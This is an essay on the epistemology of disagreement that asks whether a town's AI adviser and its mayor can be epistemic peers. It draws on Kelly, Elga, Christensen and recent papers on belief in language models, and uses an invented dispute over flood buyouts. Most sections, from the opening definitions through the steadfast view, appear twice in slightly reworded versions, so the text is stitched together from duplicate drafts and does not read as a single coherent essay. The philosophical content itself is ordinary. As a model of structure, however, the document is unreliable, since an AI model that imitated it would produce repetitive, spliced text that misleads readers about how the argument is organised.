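# Whether an AI System and an Elected Official Can Count as Epistemic Peers

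## What does it take to be someone's epistemic peer?

An epistemic peer is someone about as well placed as you to answer a given question correctly. An epistemic superior is better placed, and an epistemic inferior is worse placed. These terms belong to the epistemology of disagreement, a field that philosophers have worked on as a group only since about 2000. They ask what you should believe when you learn that someone else has reached a different answer, and most of their replies depend on who that person is. If a child believes that hell lies at the centre of the earth, you need not reconsider your own view. An amateur baseball fan has good reason to reconsider if a historian of the game disagrees with him about its greatest player. The case is harder when your sister, who remembers family holidays about as well as you do, remembers a different town. All three examples appear in *Disagreement*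 (2018), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of the field.

Philosophers developed these ideas for pairs of people. A government can also take advice from an AI system, meaning a language model plus the instructions, tools and data that someone gives it for a task. When such a system and an elected official disagree, one may be better placed to judge the question, or they may be peers.

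In an invented example, a river town has a neighbourhood of older houses on low ground behind a levee. The town's AI adviser recommends buying out the flood-prone homes and returning the land to floodplain. The mayor wants to keep the neighbourhood where it is and raise the levee. Each has heard the other's case, and they still disagree.

The mayor and the AI system disagree about what to do, while philosophers' accounts of peer disagreement deal with what is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a disagreement over an action as a disagreement over a claim, here the claim that the town should buy out the homes. Even so, the mayor can suspend judgment about the claim but can't avoid the choice, because delaying it in effect means keeping the old levee.

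### Two definitions

Gary Gutting introduced the term "epistemic peer" in 1982 for people who are alike in "intelligence, perspicacity, honesty, thoroughness, and other relevant epistemic virtues". Kelly, in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005), kept the virtues and added evidence. On his definition two people are peers on a question if and only if

- they are equally familiar with the evidence and arguments that bear on it, and
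- they are equals in general epistemic virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias.

The requirement about evidence is the same-evidence condition, and the one about virtues is the dispositional condition, since it concerns how well each party is disposed to respond to the evidence.

Kelly compares being equal enough to count as peers to being the same height. Two people can be the same height by a tailor's standard but not by a laboratory's, and by a strict enough standard no two people are peers about anything. He thinks our ordinary standards are loose enough for some pairs to count as peers. The philosopher Nathan King has argued that pairs who meet both conditions are rare. Kelly adds that a person's epistemic virtues vary with the subject, so someone can be objective about a colleague's work but not at all objective about her own.

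In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) says that you count a friend as your peer on a claim if you think the two of you would be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed about it. He admits that this usage is nonstandard, but argues that if you think your friend would more probably be the mistaken one, it would be odd to call her your peer on that claim, however intelligent, honest and well informed she is. His definition also depends on what you think of your friend, which may differ from what is true of her. Elga accepts this because evidence about an adviser can mislead, and a person with misleading evidence can still reason well from it.

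Whether the mayor and the adviser can count as peers depends on which definition we choose. They use different evidence and different methods, so they fail any strict reading of Kelly's conditions. They could still pass Elga's test, because two parties can be wrong equally often even when they reach their conclusions differently.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the same side as Elga on this point. It lists eight "Disagreement Factors" that help to fix how likely someone is to answer a question correctly:

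- cognitive ability while answering
- the evidence brought to bear
- relevant background knowledge
- time devoted to the question
- distractions
- relevant biases
- attentiveness
- intellectual virtues

People who match on all eight will be equally likely to be right, but they can also be equally likely to be right without matching. One party may have more evidence and the other more background knowledge, and if these differences cancel out, the two are still peers. Frances, in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, describes differences that do not cancel out. An opponent may be cleverer than you but woefully uninformed, in which case you can admit his cleverness and still reasonably keep your opinion. Matheson, in *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, treats peerhood as relative to a time as well as to a proposition. The time is easy to overlook with people, because their abilities change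 slowly, but a town can replace the model behind its AI adviser overnight.

Often nobody knows how two people compare on these factors overall. You may learn that a neighbour disagrees with you about next year's property taxes and have no idea how closely she follows local politics. The encyclopedia entry suggests treating such unknown cases like those of known peers. Simpson (2013), in *Epistemic Peerhood and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, makes a related point, that denying peerhood is not enough to dismiss a disagreement. Two people who argue about healthcare policy are almost certainly not exact equals in evidence or ability, but neither may give the other's view less weight without some independent reason to think the other person is worse placed. So if the mayor observes, correctly, that a language model is nothing like a person, she has not yet given a reason to discount its advice.

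### Likelihood peers and conditional peers

"As likely as you to be right" can mean two things, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates them with a pair of cases. In one, you believe that global warming is happening. You have not heard Taylor's opinion, but she knows the basic facts about the expert consensus about as well as you do and respects it about as much. You therefore think she is as likely as you to judge the matter correctly, which makes her your likelihood peer. But you also think that if she turned out to deny that warming is happening, there would be at least a 95 per cent chance that you were the one who was right. She is therefore not your conditional peer, meaning someone you think is as likely as you to be right given that the two of you disagree.

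The other case concerns mathematics homework. Janice and Danny have taken the same classes and earned nearly the same grades. When their answers have differed, each has been right 40 per cent of the time, and both have been wrong the other 20 per cent. Danny finishes the next problem and has no reason to think either of them had an advantage on it. If he learns that Janice has a different answer, he should think hers is as likely to be right as his. She is both his likelihood peer and his conditional peer.

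It may seem strange that Taylor could be your equal in general and so far behind you in a dispute. A little arithmetic removes the puzzle. Let *d* be the probability that two parties disagree, and let *a* and *b* be the probabilities that each is right when they do. Whenever they agree they are right or wrong together, so the whole difference in their accuracy comes from the disagreements:

accuracy of A − accuracy of B = *d* × (*a* − *b*)

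Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that Taylor denies warming. With *a* at 0.95 and *b* at 0.05, the difference in overall accuracy is 0.02 × 0.90, or 0.018. That is less than two percentage points, and most people would call it a tie. (If the two accuracies were exactly equal, *a* and *b* would have to be equal too.)

An adviser could thus match the mayor's record over hundreds of routine questions and still be right, or wrong, nearly every time they disagree. When disagreements are few, overall accuracy is very weak evidence of who is right in them, so the mayor needs their record in those cases.

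### The equal weight view

On the equal weight view, a peer's conclusion deserves the same weight as your own. The standard example, from David Christensen, is a restaurant bill that five friends agree to split evenly after adding a 20 per cent tip. You work out in your head that each share is $43, and a friend who is just as good at such sums gets $45. Most people feel that you should now think the two answers about equally probable. On this view, peers should average their confidence in a claim, not their answers, so neither of you should conclude that the share is $44. If one peer believes a claim to degree 0.7 and the other to degree 0.3, both should move to 0.5.

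Elga refined the view so that it covers every adviser, peer or not. When you learn that an adviser disagrees with you, he holds, your confidence that you are right should equal a certain prior conditional probability:

new P(I am right) = prior P(I am right, given that we disagree in circumstances *C*)

"Prior" here refers to your opinion of yourself and the adviser once you set aside your reasoning about the disputed issue, not to your opinion at an earlier date, so it builds in the independence principle. The circumstances are whatever you have learned about how the disagreement arose. If you know that your friend cannot think clearly in hot weather, and you were already 80 per cent confident that she would be the one in error in a hot-weather dispute, you should be 80 per cent confident that she is wrong when such a dispute occurs. The clause about circumstances also covers absurd answers.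 If you calculate your share of a modest bill as $28 and your friend says $280, you may favour your own answer, because even before doing the sum you would have expected a friend whose answer struck you as insane to have made a mistake. Elga excludes the steps of your own calculation from the circumstances, because otherwise the rule would amount to trusting whatever you had already concluded.

The same account covers superiors and inferiors. If the mayor, leaving aside her own estimate of the flood risk, would expect the adviser to be right in four out of five disputes about the river, she should be 80 per cent confident that it is right when one arises. If she then learns that its river data stop in the year before a dam opened upstream, the circumstances have changed and her confidence should drop. The figure can also differ from subject to subject. Elga remarks that you might count someone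 as a peer in arithmetic but as less than a peer about euthanasia, and his longest example, in which two friends called Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, depends on this.

Elga's main argument for the view concerns a horse race. You and a friend, whom you consider as good a judge as yourself, watch a close finish. You are confident that Horse A won, and she is equally confident that Horse B did. If it were reasonable for you to stay 70 per cent confident in your verdict, you would gain some evidence that you are the better judge, since you would have reason to think that you got this race right and she got it wrong. After a hundred such disagreements, with no outside information about who won, you would credit yourself with about seventy correct calls and her with about thirty. You would then be almost certain that you were the better judge, even though you had only compared her verdicts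 with yours. Elga calls this absurd, and says it is just as absurd if you are in fact the better judge. The same reasoning rules out giving your own verdict less weight than a peer's.

Philosophers call this faulty procedure bootstrapping. A mayor does it if she counts every disagreement with her adviser as the adviser's mistake. After a few years, she will have what looks like a long record of bad advice, even if no flood or other event ever tested that advice.

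### The steadfast reply

On the steadfast view, you may sometimes keep your belief unchanged when a peer disagrees. Kelly defended a version of it in 2005 by arguing against the idea that peers who disagree are in perfectly symmetrical positions. He grants that their positions are symmetrical before they look at the evidence, when neither is cleverer, better informed or better at reasoning. But once you and a peer have drawn opposite conclusions from the evidence, you think she has misjudged it. How well she has judged the evidence is relevant to whether you should credit her conclusion, so Kelly sees no reason why you shouldn't treat this difference as breaking the tie. You need not think her a worse judge in general. You need only assume that you did better on this occasion, as one chess player can decisively beat another of equal skill. Whether you are right to assume this depends on which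 of you has in fact read the evidence correctly.

The chess comparison, though attractive, leaves out something that Elga's argument relies on. Both chess players can see the checkmate, but peers who disagree often have nothing similar to check, and whether each side is right is what they are disputing. Kelly himself later wrote that "there is no magic red light" to show when someone has responded to the evidence correctly, a line that Simpson quotes against him.

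Kelly has a second argument, which I think establishes less than he wanted. He starts from the fact that whether anyone actually disagrees with you is partly an accident. If a tyrant put to death everyone who would have disagreed with you, your belief would be no better supported than before. So he argues that you should worry about the strength of the reasons dissenters could give, whether or not any dissenters exist. Similarly, if the town instructed its adviser never to contradict the mayor, the adviser's silence would not strengthen her case for the levee.

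## What does it take to be someone's epistemic peer?

An epistemic peer is someone about as well placed as you to answer a given question correctly. An epistemic superior is better placed, and an epistemic inferior is worse placed. The terms come from the epistemology of disagreement, which asks what you should believe once you learn that someone else has reached a different answer. Most replies depend on who that person is. You need not reconsider your view because a child believes that hell lies at the centre of the earth. An amateur baseball fan does have good reason to reconsider if a historian of the game disagrees with him about its greatest player. It is harder to say what you should believe when your sister, who remembers family holidays about as well as you do, disagrees with you about which town you visited. All three examples appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's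 *Disagreement* (2018), a survey of the field.

Philosophers developed these ideas for pairs of people. A government can also take advice from an AI system, which here means a language model together with the instructions, tools and data that someone gives it for a task. When such a system and an elected official reach different conclusions, one may be better placed to judge, or they may be peers.

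In an invented example, a river town has a neighbourhood of older houses on low ground behind a levee. The town's AI adviser recommends that the town buy out the flood-prone homes and return the land to floodplain. The mayor wants to keep the neighbourhood where it is and raise the levee. The adviser and the mayor have each presented their case, and they still disagree.

The mayor and the AI system disagree about what to do, while the philosophers' tools are for disagreements about what is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a disagreement about an action as a disagreement about a claim, in this case the claim that the town should buy out the homes. The mayor can suspend judgment about that claim, but she still has to choose, because putting off the decision is in effect a decision to live with the old levee.

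### Two definitions

Gary Gutting introduced the term "epistemic peer" in 1982 for people who are alike in "intelligence, perspicacity, honesty, thoroughness, and other relevant epistemic virtues". Kelly, in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005), kept the virtues and added evidence. On his definition two people are peers on a question if and only if

- they are equally familiar with the evidence and arguments that bear on it, and
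- they are equals in general epistemic virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias.

The requirement about evidence is called the same-evidence condition, and the requirement about virtues is called the dispositional condition because it concerns how well each party tends to respond to the evidence.

Whether two people count as peers depends on how strict the standard of equality is. Kelly compares this to height. Two people can be the same height by a tailor's standard but not by a laboratory's. On a strict enough standard, no two people are ever peers about anything, but he thinks ordinary standards are loose enough for some pairs to qualify. The philosopher Nathan King has argued that pairs who meet both conditions are rare. Kelly adds that the virtues vary with the subject, so someone can be objective about a colleague's work but far from objective about her own.

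In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) says that you count a friend as your peer on a claim if you think that, were you to disagree about it, you would both be equally likely to be mistaken. He admits that this usage is nonstandard, but argues that it would be odd to call a friend your peer on a claim if you thought she would more probably be the mistaken one, however intelligent, honest and well informed she is. His definition depends on what you think of your friend, which may differ from what is true of her. Elga accepts this because evidence about an adviser can mislead, and a person can still reason well from misleading evidence.

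The mayor and the adviser use different information and methods, so they are not peers on any strict reading of Kelly's conditions. They could still be peers by Elga's test, because two parties can have equal error rates even if they form their judgments differently.

The account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is closer to Elga's. It lists eight "Disagreement Factors" that help to fix how likely someone is to answer a question correctly:

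- cognitive ability while answering
- the evidence brought to bear
- relevant background knowledge
- time devoted to the question
- distractions
- relevant biases
- attentiveness
- intellectual virtues

People who match on all eight will be equally likely to be right, but the reverse does not hold. One party may have more evidence and the other more background knowledge, and the two are still peers if these differences cancel out. Frances, in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, describes a case where the differences do not cancel out. If an opponent is cleverer than you but woefully uninformed, you can admit his cleverness and still reasonably keep your opinion. Matheson, in *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, ties peerhood to a time as well as to a proposition. The time is easy to overlook with people, whose abilities change slowly, but it matters for an AI adviser because a town can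 replace the underlying model overnight.

Often nobody knows how the factors add up. You may learn that a neighbour disagrees with you about next year's property taxes and have no idea how closely she follows local politics. The encyclopedia entry suggests treating such unknown cases like those of known peers. It compares them to cases where a decision depends on body weight, in which you would decide the same way whether two people weighed the same or you could not tell who was heavier. *Epistemic Peerhood and the Epistemology of Disagreement* (Simpson 2013) makes a related point against anyone who hopes to avoid the challenge of disagreement by denying peerhood. Two people who argue about healthcare policy are almost certainly not exact equals in evidence or ability, but neither may discount the other's view without an independent reason to think the other person is worse placed. So if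 the mayor observes, correctly, that a language model is nothing like a person, she has not yet given a reason to discount its advice.

### Likelihood peers and conditional peers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses of "as likely as you to be right." A likelihood peer is someone you think is as likely as you to judge a matter correctly, while a conditional peer is someone you think is as likely as you to be right supposing that the two of you disagree. In one of its cases, you believe that global warming is happening. You haven't heard Taylor's opinion, but she knows the basic facts about the expert consensus about as well as you do and respects it about as much, so you consider her a likelihood peer. However, you think that if she turned out to deny that warming is happening, there would be about a 95 per cent chance that you were the one who was right, so she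 is not your conditional peer.

In the other case, Janice and Danny are doing mathematics homework. They have taken the same classes and earned nearly the same grades. When their answers have differed, each has been right 40 per cent of the time, and both have been wrong the other 20 per cent. Danny finishes the next problem and has no reason to think that either of them had an advantage on it. If he learns that Janice has a different answer, he should think hers is as likely to be right as his. She is both his likelihood peer and his conditional peer.

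It may seem strange that Taylor could be your equal in general and so far behind you in a dispute. A little arithmetic removes the puzzle. Let *d* be the probability that two parties disagree, and let *a* and *b* be the probabilities that each is right when they do. Whenever they agree they are right or wrong together, so the whole difference in their accuracy comes from the disagreements:

accuracy of A − accuracy of B = *d* × (*a* − *b*)

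Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that Taylor denies warming. With *a* at 0.95 and *b* at 0.05, the difference in overall accuracy is 0.02 × 0.90, or 0.018. That is less than two percentage points, and most people would call it a tie. (If the two accuracies were exactly equal, *a* and *b* would have to be equal too.)

An adviser could thus roughly match the mayor's accuracy over hundreds of routine questions and still be right, or wrong, nearly every time they disagree. When they rarely disagree, overall accuracy is a poor guide to which of them is right when they do. The mayor needs the adviser's record in those disagreements.

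### The equal weight view

On the equal weight view, a peer's conclusion deserves the same weight as your own. The standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from David Christensen, is a restaurant bill. Five friends agree to add a 20 per cent tip and split the total evenly. You work out in your head that each share is $43, and a friend who is just as good at such sums gets $45. Christensen holds that you should now think the two answers about equally probable. On this view, peers should average their confidence in a claim, not their answers, so you shouldn't conclude that the share is $44. If one peer believes a claim to degree 0.7 and the other to degree 0.3, both should move to 0.5.

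Elga refined the view so that it covers every adviser, peer or not. When you learn that an adviser disagrees with you, he holds, your confidence that you are right should equal a certain prior conditional probability:

new P(you are right) = prior P(you are right, given that you disagree in circumstances *C*)

Your "prior" opinion of yourself and the adviser is the one you hold when you set aside your reasoning about the disputed issue, not the one you held at an earlier date. Philosophers call this requirement the independence principle. The circumstances are whatever you have learned about how the disagreement arose. Suppose you know that your friend cannot think straight in hot weather, and you are 80 per cent confident that in a hot-weather dispute she would be the one in error. When such a dispute comes, you should still be 80 per cent confident that the error is hers. The same clause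 covers absurd answers. If you calculate your share of a modest bill as $28 and your friend says $280, you may favour your own answer, because even before doing the sum you would have expected a friend whose answer seemed insane to you to have made a mistake. Elga excludes the steps of your own calculation from the circumstances, because otherwise the rule would amount to trusting whatever you had already concluded.

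Superiors and inferiors now need no separate treatment. Suppose that, leaving aside her own estimate of the flood risk, the mayor would expect the adviser to be right in four out of five disputes about the river. When a dispute arises, she should be 80 per cent confident that the adviser is right. If she then learns that its river data stop in the year before a dam opened upstream, her confidence should drop. Her confidence can also differ from subject to subject. Elga remarks that you might count someone as a peer in arithmetic but as less than a peer about euthanasia, and his longest example, in which two friends, Ann and Beth, disagree about abortion, depends on such differences between subjects.

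Elga's main argument for the view concerns a horse race. You and a friend, whom you consider as good a judge as yourself, watch the finish. You are confident that Horse A won, and she is equally confident that Horse B did. If it were reasonable for you to stay 70 per cent confident in your own verdict, you would gain some evidence that you are the better judge, since you would have reason to think that you got this race right and she got it wrong. After a hundred such disagreements, with no outside information about who won, you would credit yourself with about seventy correct calls and her with about thirty, and you would be almost certain that you were the better judge. Yet all you would have done is compare her verdicts with yours. Elga calls this absurd, and thinks it just as absurd if you are in fact the better judge. The same reasoning rules out giving your own verdict less weight than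 a peer's.

Philosophers use the term "bootstrapping" for the faulty procedure of assuming you are right in each disagreement and then counting those disagreements as evidence that the other person is less reliable. A mayor who blames every disagreement with her adviser on the adviser will, after a few years, have what looks like a long record of bad advice, even if none of it was ever tested against events.

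### The steadfast reply

On the steadfast view, you may sometimes keep your belief unchanged when a peer disagrees. Kelly defended a version of it in 2005 by arguing against the idea that peers who disagree are in perfectly symmetrical positions. He grants that their positions are symmetrical before they look at the evidence, since neither is cleverer, better informed or better at reasoning. But once they reach opposite conclusions, it appears from where you stand that the other person has misjudged the evidence. How well she judged it is relevant to whether you should credit her conclusion, so Kelly suggests that you may treat this difference as breaking the tie. You need only assume that you did better on this occasion, not that she is a worse judge in general, just as one chess player may decisively beat another of equal skill. Whether it is rational to keep your belief will typically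 depend on which of you judged the evidence correctly.

Both chess players can see the checkmate, but peers who disagree often have nothing comparable to show them who is right, and each side's sense of having won is itself in dispute. Elga's argument relies on this difference, which the chess comparison leaves out. Kelly himself later wrote that "there is no magic red light" to show when someone has responded to the evidence correctly, and Simpson uses this line against the 2005 argument.

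Kelly also argued that whether anyone actually disagrees with you is partly an accident. If a tyrant put to death everyone who would have disagreed with you, you would have no better grounds for your belief than before. So you should worry about how strong dissenters' reasons would be, whether or not any dissenters exist. Likewise, if the river town instructed its adviser never to contradict the mayor, the adviser's silence would not strengthen her case for the levee. This establishes less than Kelly wanted, though, because dissent that nobody arranged may still be evidence even though arranged silence is not.

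In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly (2011) partly changed his mind, arguing that reading the evidence correctly does not by itself entitle you to ignore a peer. He imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and shows the proof to her colleagues one by one. The proof is sound, but each colleague, working independently, says it is not. It would be unreasonable for her to stay practically certain after hearing from all of them, and if she should be less certain by then, she should already have been a little less certain after the first.

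Kelly still rejects the equal weight view. Suppose the evidence supports a confidence of only 0.3 in some hypothesis, but two peers misread it and arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. On the equal weight view, it is reasonable for them to settle on 0.8 after they meet, despite their mistakes. On Kelly's alternative, the total evidence view, what you should believe depends on both the original evidence and the fact that your peer read it as she did. A person who read strong evidence correctly should move towards her peer, but less than halfway. Kelly agrees with Elga that both spectators in the horse race should suspend judgment, since their only evidence is how the finish looked to each of them, and these conflicting impressions balance. He also allows that where the evidence permits a range of reasonable opinion, two people who differ very slightly may both keep their opinions.

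The case of the two blunderers is a fair objection to equal weight, though the mathematician's story partly answers it, because a competent colleague's agreement is evidence even when it misleads. Kelly's view also gives the mayor less guidance than it seems to. On that view, she should adjust her opinion less if she has read the flood studies correctly, but she and the adviser disagree about whether she has. In practice, if the adviser is her peer and their opinions are far apart, she will have to lose some confidence on either view, though the philosophers differ over how much.

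### One dispute, four questions

If someone can be your peer in arithmetic and not about euthanasia, it makes little sense to ask whether the mayor and the adviser are peers "on the buyout". A policy question of that size divides into narrower component questions. In the river town there are four:

- How likely is a severe flood? (factual)
- How many households would accept an offer for their homes? (local)
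- Would the council fund the buyout? (political)
- How much is keeping a community together worth? (evaluative)

A difference over any one of these can produce the whole dispute. Suppose the mayor and the adviser agree completely about the river, but the adviser forecasts that eight in ten households would sell and the mayor expects three in ten. If eight in ten leave, the town has little left behind the levee to protect, whereas with three in ten it has paid for a buyout and still needs the higher levee for everyone who stayed. Each recommendation is sensible on its own forecast, and comparing flood models would not resolve the disagreement.

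Philosophers of disagreement mostly discuss questions that have a correct answer, or that the parties can reasonably assume have one. A count of signed offers will show how many households accepted, and a roll-call vote will show what the council did. River levels over many years will at least help test the flood estimate. But no later count will show what the community was worth, and we need to decide whether that question has a correct answer before asking whether the mayor or the adviser is better placed to answer it.

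## Can an AI system disagree with an official at all, and who exactly are the two parties?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that two people disagree about a claim when they take different attitudes to it, as when one believes it and the other disbelieves it or suspends judgment. On that definition, the mayor can disagree only with something that has beliefs. If the town's AI adviser has none, its recommendation is not an opposing view, and the mayor cannot count it as a peer, a superior or an inferior. Medical ethicists already use the word "disagreement" for machines, as Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) do in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, but that usage doesn't show that machines have beliefs.

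### The case that a language model believes nothing

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that language models are not epistemic agents. A model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. They describe this process as a walk on a graph in which nothing distinguishes true continuations from false ones. They divide human judgment into seven stages, pair each with a stage of the model's processing, and find a "fault line" at every stage. The last column of the table below relates each fault line to peerhood.

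| Fault line | People, on this account | Language models, on this account | Bearing on peerhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | start from perception and social experience | start from text | same-evidence condition |
| Parsing | interpret a whole situation | cut text into tokens | slight, unless it causes errors |
| Experience | draw on memories, learned concepts and intuitive physics and psychology | draw on statistical associations | background knowledge |
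| Motivation | have emotions, goals and values | have no aims of their own | dispositional condition |
| Causality | reason with causes and counterfactuals | rely on surface correlations | dispositional condition |
| Metacognition | notice uncertainty and can suspend judgment | must always produce an output | dispositional condition |
| Value | express identity and morality, with something at stake | predict text, with nothing at stake | evaluative questions |

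Some of these differences have little to do with belief. Suppose a resident says at a public hearing, with heavy sarcasm, that she would love to move house again. The mayor hears her tone, but the AI adviser has only the minutes and may count her as willing to sell. Quattrociocchi and colleagues use sarcasm as an example of the grounding fault, though they say newer models handle it better, if not reliably. But a councillor, who clearly has beliefs, could make the same mistake if he had only read the minutes.

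An AI system may even be less prone than an official to motivated bias. Kelly's list of epistemic virtues includes freedom from bias, and a mayor who needs the neighbourhood's votes has a motive to believe that the levee will hold. A model doesn't stand for election, although its training can give it other biases, including political ones.

The metacognitive fault would be the most serious, because a party that cannot suspend judgment cannot respond well to thin evidence. However, a model that has to produce an output does not have to produce a verdict, since it can output the sentence "the river data are too sparse to settle this". Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that such sentences are only linguistic constructions, with no internal signal of confidence behind them. That is a claim about how models behave, and experiments can test it.

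They also say that the condition they describe does not depend on a system's error rate. So someone could accept all seven fault lines and still think the adviser is right about the river as often as the mayor is.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) takes the objection further. On this view, words have content because of what a speaker believes they mean and intends to communicate, and a model trained to predict tokens has, at most, beliefs about which tokens go together. The adviser's sentence "the town should buy out the homes" would make no claim, so the mayor would have nothing to disagree with. But she knows what the sentence would mean if the city engineer had written it, and she can check how often the adviser's sentences are true when read that way.

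### Reliability without belief

Kelly's *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* suggests an answer to the objection with a case in which you and a friend have thermometers that have been equally reliable in the past. Yours reads 68 degrees and hers reads 72. You have no reason to trust yours over hers merely because it is yours, and it makes no difference that neither thermometer believes anything. *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2012) extends the comparison to people, whom we treat as thermometers when we use their beliefs as more or less reliable indicators of the facts. If a peer's belief matters to the mayor because it is a reliable indicator, an equally reliable AI output should matter to her too.

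The philosopher Rico Hauswald has built a similar account of epistemic authority, which Bell (2026) sets out and criticises in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*. Because people defer to some things that give no testimony and hold no beliefs, Hauswald proposes that an epistemic authority is anything that supplies sufficiently strong indicators of whether a claim is true. Indicators are sufficiently strong when you should adopt the attitude they suggest. An AI system can meet this definition. Bell objects that a tree's rings can too, since they reliably indicate the tree's age, and that Hauswald has therefore reduced authority to reliability.

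This is a reasonable complaint about the word "authority", but a weaker one about peerhood. A forester who guesses that a tree is 80 years old and then counts 60 rings needs to know how often each method goes wrong to decide which figure to trust. Elga's definition of a peer uses only that information. By that definition, even a coin is the peer of anyone who is purely guessing at a yes-or-no question. This is harmless, because the guesser should be 50 per cent confident whatever the coin shows.

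Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, defend the comparison between AI and human experts against Boisseau's criticism. They say the comparison was meant only to show that an AI system can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not to prove that it is an expert. They add that "scientific instrument" and "expert" need not exclude each other. The town's adviser fits both descriptions quite well, since it answers follow-up questions as the city engineer does, and the mayor can judge it by its past readings as she would a river gauge.

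Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, wants officials and other users to weigh AI outputs alongside their own reasons. He argues that AI systems already seem to serve as epistemic authorities, and that this is a reason to reject accounts of authority that require belief. The argument is too quick, because anyone who holds such an account will deny that AI systems serve as authorities.

Much of the dispute depends on how a peer is defined. If only a believer can be thoughtful, the adviser fails Kelly's dispositional condition whatever its record. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, use virtue-based accounts to deny that AI systems can have genuine expertise. Elga's test does not mention virtues, so a system with no beliefs can pass it.

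Kelly's reasons for including the virtues leave room for a compromise. He introduces them, along with better access to the evidence, as advantages that would justify deferring to someone. When another person has seen more of the evidence, Kelly says, it makes sense to treat her beliefs as indicators of what that evidence supports. If thoughtfulness matters because it makes someone's conclusions better indicators, then a system whose conclusions are equally good indicators fulfills the purpose of the condition, whether or not we call it thoughtful.

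A likelihood definition leaves out what partners in a shared inquiry owe each other. Marušić and White, in *Disagreement and alienation*, argue that such partners are answerable to each other, and that this rules out treating each other's conflicting judgments as evidence. If a mayor told a councillor that she had discounted his opinion by 40 per cent because of his record on drainage, she would be failing to answer him. She doesn't seem to owe the AI adviser an answer in the same way. So the adviser may be her peer as a source of evidence about the river without being her partner in deciding what the town should do.

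### Does the adviser have a settled view?

Even on a likelihood definition, the adviser needs a view that the mayor can compare with her own. If its answer changes whenever somebody rewords the question, it has none. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single hidden number, standing for a degree of belief, could predict a model's answers to many different questions about the same case. They used 500 cases from each of three fields: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For every case they asked each model for a numerical probability, two ratings on a five-point scale and thirteen yes-or-no decisions, some of them framed as bets. They modelled each decision as

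logit P(yes) = α + β × logit(*z*)

Here *z* is the hidden degree of belief, between 0 and 1, and logit(*z*) is the logarithm of *z*/(1 − *z*). Each question has its own α and β. Because β is always positive, a stronger belief makes "yes" more probable.

Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered outcomes correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, whose choices often changed when the same decision was presented as a bet. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the answers together.

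The confidence a capable model states predicts what it will choose when offered a bet. This is evidence that its expressions of confidence are more than linguistic constructions, but not that the stated number is accurate. Smolin and Wilder also accept that a sceptic could grant every result and still deny that the models believe anything. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, says a system has a "quasi-belief" when its behaviour can be interpreted as if it believed something. For the mayor's purposes, a quasi-belief about the river is enough. Even *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), which denies that models have unified beliefs, allows the word "belief" for a carefully specified functional role.

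Officials might not do well on the same test. A mayor may assure residents that the levee is sound while paying for flood insurance on her own house. Her public position is partly a promise and partly a bid for support, so we should compare the adviser's forecast with her private estimate.

### One answer or many

A model can reason differently each time it receives the same question, because it picks its words partly at random. To measure the effect, Smolin and Wilder had two models, neither the strongest in the study, reason about 30 cases in every field. They sampled five separate pieces of reasoning per case and asked repeatedly for a probability after each one. About half the variance in a model's answers to the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

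This affects how the town should consult its adviser. Call the variance of a single answer *v*, and suppose that half of it comes from the reasoning. Asking for *m* estimates after the same reasoning and averaging them leaves a variance of

*v* × (1/2 + 1/(2*m*))

which never falls below half of *v*. Averaging *k* estimates from fresh runs leaves *v*/*k*. Ten estimates after one piece of reasoning therefore leave 55 per cent of the original variance, while ten fresh runs leave 10 per cent. Fresh runs cannot remove an error that they all share, such as an outdated map of the floodplain.

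Suppose an AI system recommends the buyout in seven runs out of ten and the levee in the other three. A mayor who favors the levee and asks once has a three-in-ten chance of getting an answer that agrees with her. The system's position is better defined as its typical output, which still conflicts with her view.

### Which AI system, and which official?

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin 2026) reviews philosophers' proposals for where a language model's beliefs would be, if it had any. One candidate is the model itself, meaning its architecture and trained weights. Another is the hardware, but one conversation can move between servers in different states, and one chip can serve many conversations at once. A third is the "virtual instance", which is the model as it runs in a single conversation. Chalmers prefers the conversation thread, which can continue even if the provider switches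 models partway through. Beckmann and Butlin defend the virtual instance but also take seriously views based on the persona a model adopts.

A more practical problem for the mayor is that the conversation contradicting her began this morning and has no track record. She could judge a human adviser by that person's own record, but for the AI adviser she has to use the record of the whole system, over many earlier questions, and choose which past outputs to count. The model's results on medical examinations are weak evidence of how well it judges rivers, while the adviser's own record in the town may be only a few months long. Tests of the bare model can also mislead her, because search tools, stored documents and memory all affect what a deployed product does, as *Six misconceptions about large language models* points out.

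We also have to choose what counts as the official's view. "The mayor's view" may mean what she thinks on her own, or the position of an office with an engineer, a planner, caseworkers and many briefings, some written with AI. An office may not have a single belief either. The engineer may doubt the levee while the planner supports it, and the mayor may sign a compromise that neither would have written. Anyone who denies that the AI adviser can be a party to a disagreement because it lacks a unified mind should have doubts about the office too.

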